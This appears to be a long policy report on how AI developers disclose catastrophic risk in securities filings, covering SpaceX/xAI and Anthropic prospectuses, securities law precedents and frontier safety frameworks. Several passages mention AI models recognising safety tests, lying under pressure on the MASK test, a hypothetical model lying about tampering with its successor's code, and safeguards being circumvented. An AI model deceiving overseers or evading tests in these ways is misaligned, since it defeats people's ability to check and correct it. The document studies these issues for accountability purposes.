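AI looks like a minor part of SpaceX's business only when measured by revenue, which reflects past sales. Investors buy shares for future profits, which depend more on where the company is spending its money and what it expects to sell. Even if the market estimate is far too high (Gizmodo called it "frankly absurd"), SpaceX can hardly use it to attract investors and then treat AI as a minor matter when it lists the risks.

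Even the 17% would not make the risk negligible. SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Axios. If AI accounts for 17% of that, or about $300 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys only the AI business, the expected loss is $300 million a year. If AI accounts for 93%, the expected loss is about $1.6 billion a year. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but even the lower figure is comparable to the $500 million SpaceX set aside for lawsuits.

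SpaceX is also exposed to disasters at other developers. Axios reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the AI unit's revenue in early 2026. If regulators shut down Anthropic's models after an accident, SpaceX could lose some of that money even if Grok was not involved in the accident. SpaceX warned that some of its computing customers "may not be cash flow positive" and depend on outside funding. That warning is about the customers' finances, so investors would have to infer for themselves that the customers' models could also be a danger.

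Business size therefore explains little of the difference between the two filings, and public expectations probably explain more. Anthropic's chief executive had estimated the chance of human extinction, and one of its researchers had just resigned over the danger, so people would have noticed if its prospectus had left the subject out. SpaceX filed in May, before that resignation and the public alarm that followed.

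### What critics wanted SpaceX to add

Before SpaceX filed, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by the former OpenAI staff members Steven Adler and Page Hedley, joined others in writing an open letter to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. According to an account hosted by the advocacy group Encode, they argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors valued the combined company, which reportedly planned to raise up to $75 billion.

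After the filing, SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC about more ordinary omissions. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the group objected that SpaceX had not mentioned a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". It also asked why SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for impairment, which means checking whether they are still worth their recorded value.

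SpaceX had acknowledged that integrating acquired businesses "is inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", a statement that could apply to any company that has bought another. It appears twice, with small changes, within a single risk factor of the amended prospectus. Musk's post was shorter but gave investors information specific to xAI. That information also bears on safety, because a company that is rebuilding itself may have lost people who knew how its safeguards worked.

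SpaceX's business risk factors also omit Grok's best-known embarrassment, when the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The absence of an incident does not mean that it was minor or never happened. SpaceX introduced its risk factors with a notice that it mentions past events "by way of example only", and that these examples do not indicate whether other events have occurred or how likely they are. Given that notice, hardly any omission could prove the company wrong.

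### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI's risk factors would make a good third case, but the public cannot read them yet. On June 8, 2026, the company announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1 and had not decided when to go public. It said "we expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*. In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment", as Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. OpenAI has not announced a target date.

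Waiting to go public may well be sensible for OpenAI, since a private company faces less pressure to show growth every quarter. But it also means OpenAI does not have to publish a prospectus while the public is especially worried about its models.

OpenAI's June draft is probably out of date in at least one important way, because OpenAI wrote it before announcing that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. When the prospectus appears, readers can check whether it tells investors about OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level and what a halt would cost. They may have little time to do this before trading begins, since Anthropic's shares started trading only 24 days after its public filing.

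### AI risks in 30,000 annual reports

Most AI risk factors come from companies that, unlike Anthropic and SpaceX, only use the technology. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports, filed on the SEC's Form 10-K, from over 7,000 companies across five years. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in the 2024 filings. The paper also analysed the disclosures qualitatively and concluded that many were generic or contained little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

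Part of the increase must be due to far more companies using AI in 2024 than in 2020. But the SEC had also repeatedly warned companies to describe AI risks more accurately, and it had taken action against misleading claims about AI. The easiest response to such pressure is to add a paragraph too general to be called false. A company that did so would count towards the 43% just like one that had investigated its own systems and reported the results.

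The study is good evidence that generic AI disclosure is common, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. If all 7,000 companies had filed in 2024, about 3,000 of them would have mentioned AI risk. Perhaps ten companies in the world were building the most capable models, and even if all ten had warned of extinction in detail, they would have made up only about 0.3% of those 3,000. Several of the ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, weren't in the sample because they were private in 2024 and filed no annual reports.

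### How researchers measure boilerplate

No one can read 30,000 filings closely, so researchers use computer programs to estimate how generic a text is. One method is to look for phrases that many companies use. The program splits every filing into short strings of words, often four words long, and marks the strings that appear in a large proportion of filings. A company's boilerplate score rises with the proportion of its text that is in sentences containing marked strings.

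SpaceX would lose points for warning more than twenty times of harm to its "business, financial condition, results of operations, and future prospects", or nearly the same phrase. This can be unfair, since the phrase also ends the paragraph about the FAA's mishap investigations, one of the most specific in the document. The method can also miss boilerplate. Anthropic's phrase about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is boilerplate among AI developers, but it would look original in a sample of 7,000 companies because too few of them build advanced AI for the program to flag it as common.

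Another method counts specific details. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, used software that recognises names, places, organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the number of these by the length of the text. Two sentences from SpaceX's prospectus show how this works:

- The sentence about the Irish inquiry has about 40 words and five such details: a date, a regulator, Europe, the European Union and a privacy law. That is roughly 12 per 100 words.
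- The sentence in which SpaceX warns that it may not find all "AI-related issues, deficiencies, and failures before they arise" has about 30 words and no such details, so it scores zero.

Here the score matches a careful reader's judgment. It works less well for events that have not happened, which have no date, victims or case number. SpaceX's warning about colliding satellites would score close to zero, although it explains what could start the disaster and how it would spread. Anthropic's warning that a flaw could pass from one model to the next would also score close to zero. A company could raise its score by naming ten laws without telling readers anything more about its models.

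A third approach compares a company's filing with the previous year's. If nearly all the words are the same, the company may have copied the text without reconsidering it. Copying may be reasonable for a hazard that hardly changes, such as an earthquake near a launch site, but it is more suspicious when the company has released several more capable models in the meantime. A similarity score can also miss the most important edits. If a company changes "third parties may use our models for cyberattacks" to "third parties have used our models for cyberattacks", it is disclosing that the misuse has happened, but 99.98% of a 10,000-word section is unchanged.

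Researchers cannot yet apply this test to Anthropic because it has not filed its first annual report. When it does, they can compare the passages on models that recognise tests and on the "large and growing share" of code that models write. Anthropic's models will have changed by then, so identical wording would suggest that the company had not updated its warnings.

For catastrophic risks, a better measure might be the number of claims that an outsider could check within a year. "Outside testers got past our safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts" would count, because another team could repeat the test, but "Our models may assist attackers" would not. People or language models could do the counting if someone checked a sample of their judgements. Companies would no doubt learn to write for this measure too, but to score well they would have to make claims that someone might refute.

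### Whether investors pay attention

Share prices respond to risk factors, which suggests that at least some of them are informative. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors, and that investors took this information into account when they valued the shares. Hope, Hu and Lu found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that financial analysts were better at judging those companies' risks.

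These findings are evidence that risk factors do more than protect companies from lawsuits, but weaker evidence that better wording alone would change what investors do. A company with a lot going on has more names and dates to put in its filing, and its share price may move because of the events rather than how the company describes them. In SpaceX's case, the Irish inquiry began three months before the prospectus appeared, so investors who followed the news already knew about it.

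A bigger problem in applying this research to catastrophes is that they are too rare for researchers to compare warnings with outcomes, even by pooling the records of all the leading AI developers. For ordinary risks, researchers can eventually make that comparison. If 7,000 companies each have a 5% chance of a major lawsuit in a given year, about 350 will be sued, enough to show whether the companies with longer warnings were sued more often.

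The research is more relevant to claims that outsiders can test. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack and another's stop 90%. If both write that their safeguards "may be circumvented", investors have no reason to value them differently. The safer company would gain by publishing its figure, and investors would then wonder why its rival had not done the same. But this only works if someone independent checks the figures, because otherwise the weaker company could also claim 99%.

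## When a warning to investors becomes a misleading statement

A company might gain by making up a claim that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks. In the United States, securities law helps deter this because investors can sue over false statements and the SEC can seek penalties. The law also influences whether a company writes that a problem "could" happen, writes that it has happened, or leaves it out.

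### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the filing that a company makes before selling new shares, including the prospectus. Buyers can sue if the filing contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, so buyers do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they took reasonable care.

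Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud, also covers later statements, such as annual reports. A shareholder who sues under it must prove scienter, an intent to deceive or extreme recklessness.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | the filing for a share sale, including the prospectus | any statement connected with buying or selling shares |
| The company's state of mind | irrelevant | intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
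| Leaving out a fact that the rules require | enough for a claim | enough only if it makes another statement misleading |

Section 11 is easier for investors to use, but it limits what they can recover. Someone who bought an Anthropic share at the offer price of $83 and sued when it was worth $60 could claim $23, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had a cause other than the misleading statement. Damages cannot exceed the offer price, so even if all 980 million shares became worthless, the total would be about $81 billion.

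Under Section 11, buyers must also sue within three years of the offering. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe started at 0.1% and grew by half every year, less than 5% of the risk over ten years would fall within the first three. By the time a catastrophe showed that the prospectus had been misleading, it would probably be too late to sue.

### Protection for forecasts

Companies would say little about the future if every wrong forecast led to a lawsuit. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour, a rule that protects forward-looking statements from private lawsuits. A company is not liable for a forecast if it comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Risk factors often provide the cautionary statements, which gives companies a reason to write many risk factors.

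The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it does not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. The company can still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed. A court reads a forecast together with the warnings around it, and may dismiss the case if the warnings were specific enough that no reasonable investor would have been misled. The warnings must match what the company knows. A New York judge wrote in 1996 that the doctrine does not protect someone who warns a fellow hiker about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

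Anthropic's annual reports will qualify for the safe harbour. If the company left probabilities out of its prospectus because forecasts had less protection there, it will have less reason to leave them out of its first annual report.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Neither protection helps a company that describes a past event as a future possibility. Two cases about user data established this rule in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. In both cases, the court was deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it took the shareholders' allegations as true.

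*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Judge Sandra Ikuta, 2021) describes a flaw that Google found in its social network, Google+, in spring 2018. For three years, the flaw had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked as private. Google estimated that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of people, but it kept only two weeks of access logs and could not determine how many developers had misused the data.

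An internal memo that reached senior Google executives in early April warned that disclosing the flaw would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that the chief executive would have to testify before Congress. On April 23, Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed a quarterly report that referred investors to the previous year's risk factors, which warned that a security breach could hurt the business. Alphabet said in the report that there had been "no material changes" to those risks, and repeated this in July. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October, and Alphabet's share price fell by about $76 over three days.

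The court held that the shareholders had a plausible case, because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors when the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet replied that it had fixed the flaw before filing. The court rejected this argument because Google's business depended on trust and the memo had described other weaknesses too. Ikuta contrasted the case with an earlier one that Tesla won, in which Tesla had told investors it was already having the kind of production problems it warned about. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

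The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) extended the rule to a company that did not yet know how much harm it would suffer. The creator of a personality quiz taken by about 250,000 Facebook users had used it to harvest data from more than thirty million people, which he shared with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A Facebook executive told Cambridge Analytica in December 2015 that it had broken Facebook's rules, and in 2016 the firm's chief executive refused to certify that it had deleted all the data. Yet in its February 2017 annual report, Facebook warned only that improper access to user data "could" lead to misuse and harm its reputation.

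Two of the three judges held that the warning was plausibly misleading, because Facebook had presented the risk as purely hypothetical "when that exact risk had already transpired". The third, Patrick Bumatay, argued that Facebook had warned about harm to its business and reputation, not about the misuse of data itself. No harm to its business or reputation was known in February 2017, so in his view the warning was true. He also noted that The Guardian had reported much of the story in 2015.

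Bumatay's reading fits the grammar of the sentences better, but the majority was probably right about how investors would read them. An investor who reads that a fire "could damage our reputation" will not suspect that the company's factory burned down last year. Courts elsewhere have not all agreed, and Alphabet told the Supreme Court that six appeals courts were split over whether risk factors must cover past events. The Court declined to hear Alphabet's case, and in 2024 it dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question.

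### How the rule changes what companies write

After the Alphabet decision, lawyers advised companies to update their warnings when a risk had materialised. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* also suggests telling investors that a listed risk may already have occurred. SpaceX has a similar notice, which says that it gives past events "by way of example only". Such a notice may not be enough. In the same section as its warning about data misuse, Facebook had disclosed that hacking had "occurred on our systems in the past". This did not protect the warning from a claim that it was misleading, because hacking and data misuse were different problems.

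The rule probably helps explain why the most concrete statements in the AI companies' filings are about things that have already happened. If Anthropic had written only that its models "could" break into real systems, instead of disclosing that four of them already had, it would have exposed itself to the same claim that Alphabet faced.

OpenAI will have to be similarly careful when it publishes its prospectus. It has announced that Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so writing only that a future model "may" reach that level would probably mislead investors.

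The rule applies to dangerous abilities and failed safeguards that already exist. If a developer knew that its model recognised 80% of safety tests, for example, a warning that models "may" learn to recognise tests would risk misleading investors. The rule cannot, however, make a company say more about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Opinions, silence and the missing 10% to 25%

Two Supreme Court decisions limit what investors can sue over. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had written in a filing for a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's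 basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, investors would expect a company that calls its conduct lawful to have consulted a lawyer, but they would not expect to hear about one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company that owned terminals storing a high-sulphur fuel oil but had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its shares fell by about 41% when it reported a drop in demand for storage. The Supreme Court held unanimously that shareholders cannot sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements for a "pure omission", even if another rule required disclosure. They need a half-truth, meaning a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. The Court's example was a child who tells his parents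 he had dessert but not that he ate the whole cake. The Court noted that Section 11 does cover some pure omissions.

If an investor sued Anthropic for omitting its chief executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the prospectus, they could argue that the sentence about existential risks is a half-truth. Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization" had raised concerns, which a reader might take to mean a few researchers. But Dario Amodei, who had to sign the filing as chief executive, had put the risk at 10% to 25%. His position is comparable to that of the firm's most senior lawyer in the *Omnicare* example.

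Anthropic could point out that Item 105 does not require probabilities and that Amodei was giving a personal opinion about AI in general. Its strongest answer would be that the estimate was already public. Under the reasoning in the Facebook case, investors cannot be misled about information that is already public if it reached them with enough "intensity and credibility". The early articles about Cambridge Analytica failed that test partly because Facebook had not confirmed them. Amodei gave his estimate himself, so Anthropic would probably win.

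The case would be harder if the number were secret and concerned the company's own product, for example, if a developer's safety team privately estimated a 5% chance that its newest model would cause more than $1 billion in damage within a year.

- If the developer told investors that it believed its safeguards were adequate, leaving out the estimate could make that opinion misleading under *Omnicare*.
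- If it wrote in a prospectus only that its models "could" cause serious damage, investors could argue under Section 11 that it had omitted a material risk that Item 105 required.
- If it said nothing about the danger in a later annual report, *Macquarie* would probably defeat a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5, although the SEC could still act against the company for breaking its disclosure rules.

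So once a company has gone public, saying less about a danger can be legally safer than saying something incomplete.

*Omnicare* also weakens the legal excuse for leaving out probabilities. Plaintiffs would struggle to win a false-statement suit against a company that published a sincere estimate, explained its basis and admitted that others disagreed. The greater legal risk probably comes from accident victims, who could cite the estimate as evidence that the company knew of the danger, though they could cite Amodei's interviews just as well.

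### Numbers that turned out to be false

A number about the present is much easier to prove false than a warning about the future. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil began flowing from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico. In three filings over the next two weeks, BP gave investors an estimate of up to 5,000 barrels a day. According to the SEC, BP had internal data suggesting that the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day. A government team later put it at between 52,700 and 62,200 barrels a day, more than ten times BP's estimate. In 2012, BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle the SEC's fraud charges.

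BP's problem was that its figure contradicted its own data, not that it gave a number. If BP had written only that "a substantial amount of oil could escape", the SEC would have had a much weaker case, but investors would have learned less. BP could instead have published the full range of its internal estimates, and the SEC would have had little reason to complain.

The BP comparison applies to AI developers' measurements but not to their forecasts. No internal data could show that a 10% chance of extinction is really 2%. But if a developer told investors that its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks while its own tests showed 90%, the SEC could compare the two figures as it did with BP's. The developer would be reporting one successful attack in a hundred instead of one in ten, a tenfold understatement, roughly the same as BP's understatement of the oil.

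The SEC has already taken action over false claims about AI, though in the cases below the companies exaggerated what their products could do:

- In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total over claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it fed its clients' data into AI that helped it choose investments, which it did not do.
- In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.
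- In April 2025, the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when workers did so by hand.

These cases were fairly easy to prove because someone could count how many orders the AI handled. The same rules apply to a company that understates a danger, but to prove a violation the SEC would need internal test results or a whistleblower who had seen them.

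### Whether liability makes warnings vague

SEC chair Paul Atkins blames long risk sections partly on the fear of lawsuits. In a February 2026 speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*), he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He said that many large companies had lengthened theirs after the 2020 reform meant to discourage this. An extra warning is easy to write and might defeat a lawsuit, so companies have little reason to leave one out.

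The prospectus omits Amodei's estimate, which fits this explanation. But liability also encourages companies to be specific in some cases. The safe harbour requires cautionary statements to be "meaningful", and the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to Facebook's broad warning that it could not provide "absolute security". The Alphabet rule also pushes companies to admit to specific incidents. As a result, companies seem to describe past events fairly concretely but remain vague about future risks.

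The best argument for keeping companies liable for misleading investors is that other rules on AI disclosure carry much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas BP paid $525 million to settle SEC charges that it misled investors about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

A company can't escape securities law by making a claim outside its investor filings. In the Facebook case, shareholders are also suing over what Mark Zuckerberg told Congress and what the company wrote in posts to its users. False claims in Anthropic's system cards could lead to similar lawsuits if they misled investors. But courts generally excuse vague optimism, so a company takes much less legal risk by publishing "we take safety seriously" than by publishing a test result.

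Large penalties can take years. Facebook's shareholders first sued in March 2018, and almost eight years later, in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), Judge Edward Davila was still deciding which claims could proceed. He allowed part of the claim about risk factors to go ahead. Facebook had argued that it made no sense to deceive people through warnings "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila replied that these filings are meant to inform the market. By that reasoning, a company whose prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors cannot excuse a false warning by saying that nobody would have read it.

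### Proposals to change the rules

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which cannot make rules, recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their business. Investors would learn more from these disclosures about how companies use AI, but not necessarily about how a model could cause a catastrophe.

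The SEC has also made formal proposals on other subjects. One from May 2026 would raise the threshold for the largest-company category from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains another, from November, on executives' pay.

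Atkins has also suggested a new safe harbour for risk factors, under which a company would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies". This makes sense for a supermarket chain, which has nothing special to tell investors about a war or an AI disaster. But depending on the wording, an AI developer might also claim protection for saying nothing about a disaster that its own model could cause, because the danger is well publicised and the disaster would affect most companies. The SEC could prevent this by excluding events that a company's own products might cause.

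Other changes could make it harder for shareholders to sue at all. In September 2025, the SEC decided to stop blocking public offerings by companies that require shareholders to settle disputes in arbitration, which is usually private. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has banned such requirements for federal securities claims, but other states may allow them. The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026) reports that Atkins also raised the possibility of company rules that make shareholders who sue and lose pay the other side's legal costs. Such rules would discourage some frivolous lawsuits, but also some good ones, since few shareholders would risk having to pay a company's legal costs for an eight-year case like the one against Facebook.

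## Safety frameworks: promises about future models

False statements about the past and present are easier to challenge under securities law than false statements about the future, and a safety framework mostly covers models that a company has not built yet. Outsiders can hold the company to its promises about those models only if they can tell when a model is dangerous enough to trigger the promises, and only if the company has not already rewritten them.

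### How a framework works

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most work in roughly the same way. The company picks a danger, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, or sometimes before continuing to develop it.

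Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its newest model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. It switched on stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

Anthropic acted without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model, more than three weeks before it confirmed them. Acting on doubt is safer, because a company that waited until it was 95% sure would ignore a model with a 50% chance of being over the threshold. But it also makes the announcement harder to check, because "we cannot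 rule it out" describes the company's own uncertainty, which outsiders can't measure.

### The thresholds compared

Companies describe similar dangers in quite different terms. The thresholds below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control or automated AI research |
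|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
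| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
| xAI (August 2025) | the model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | the model is dishonest in at least 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
| Meta (February 2025) | the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario | none |

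An outside laboratory could test most of the weapons thresholds if it had access to a model without safeguards. It could give 50 volunteers the model and another 50 only the internet, and ask everyone to do a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. If 20 succeeded with the model and 10 without it, the model would probably help with that step. But the frameworks don't specify whether doubling the success rate is "significant" or "meaningful", so the company could accept the result and still deny that the model had crossed the threshold.

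Such trials are also slow. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Its models already passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either.

The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as the test. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays fixed as technology improves. If it compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any one of them crossing the threshold. Meta's original framework had this weakness. Its threshold would have become harder to cross as the rest of the industry became more dangerous, because a Meta model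 would no longer "uniquely" enable a disaster once a rival's model could do the same.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check the thresholds for automated research, which depend on how fast people work inside the company. Only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024, and only Google knows what its research teams cost. OpenAI's higher, "Critical" threshold is somewhat easier to check. A model reaches it if, for example, it produces improvements as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Outsiders could estimate the pace from release dates, though a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

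Anthropic's threshold requires AI progress to double in speed, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold requires it to be about five times as fast. Anthropic would therefore probably reach its threshold much earlier, but its commitments at that point are milder. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic mostly promises more monitoring, security research and reporting.

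Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, combines misalignment and automated research into one category of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement overall, citing a stricter security standard, but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability. This criticism also applies to the other four companies. Even a clear threshold is of little use to outsiders if only the company sees the test results.

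### What xAI's numbers measured

xAI's limits look much better on paper, because they are numbers. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* with "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize" to make its models safer. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

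MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else, for instance by telling it to act as a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. An answer that contradicts the first one counts as a lie. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 cases would have stayed within xAI's limit.

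The limit is easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can run the public part of the test, MASK. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies in 60% of cases when asked to play a dishonest salesman, but always reports truthfully on its own work, would fail the test. A model that almost never lies, except when a researcher asks whether it has tampered with its successor's code, would pass, although it is far more dangerous.

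The critique is slightly overstated, because a model that lies readily under pressure is harder to supervise, and xAI said it planned to add limits based on other tests. But a 50% limit on lying in role-play is a very weak safeguard against losing control of a model.

The limit on restricted queries relates more directly to the danger, but it is based on the average query rather than a determined attacker's overall chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, which can lower or raise the risk. A model might refuse the same question every time, but an attacker who finds a trick that works can reuse it. The limit also counts all answers equally, whether they repeat a textbook or remove the hardest obstacle to building a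 weapon.

A more useful limit would specify the attacker's resources. For example, it could require that a team of ten experts fail to get detailed help within 500 hours. This test would cost much more than running a list of questions through a model, which may be why xAI chose the list.

xAI has since replaced the document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) divides the behaviours it tests into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that people can use for good or harm, such as hacking. It reasons that one behaviour can affect several dangers differently. For example, better hacking makes a rogue AI more dangerous but hardly affects bioterrorism. xAI (2026) kept the same three groups in the June version. They are a sensible way to organise tests, but a list of behaviours is not a commitment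 to do anything about them.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic made the clearest early promise. In September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy in similar terms, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

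By then, Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, which had to be large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic replaced that requirement with a more general one, saying the science was not good enough to predict such margins.

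Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right, because a three-day delay matters little and rushed tests can be worse than late ones. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses itself, and outsiders might never have discovered them otherwise. But in both cases it resolved the problem partly by relaxing the rule it had broken.

The timing of a change in May 2025 makes it harder to dismiss. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not the few employees who could steal it. This is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made the argument a year earlier, when no model was close to the threshold.

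In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development as needed, but only under two conditions. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is that it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either condition applied, since both depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

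Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.
- Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and had turned towards competition and economic growth.
- Some of the safeguards that higher levels might need were beyond any single company. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, for example, stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

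The argument about rivals depends on how Anthropic affects them. Suppose Anthropic's models pose a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and two rivals pose 0.5% each, for a total of about 1.2%. If Anthropic stopped, the total would fall to 1.0%. But if its rivals became more careless without its example and safety research, and their risk rose to 0.6% each, the total would return to 1.2%. If they became more careful because they no longer had to race Anthropic, the total would fall below 1.0%.

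Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". No one has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer the answer that lets it keep developing models.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

The main objection to these frameworks is that a promise is hard to test if the company can rewrite it before it applies. For example, if two companies promise to pause at a certain threshold, one might really pause while the other would rewrite its policy as soon as a model came close. Both could go five years without breaking their promises, so their records of compliance would not help outsiders tell them apart. Outsiders can learn more from changes to the policies, especially from whether a company tends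 to weaken a rule shortly before it would apply.

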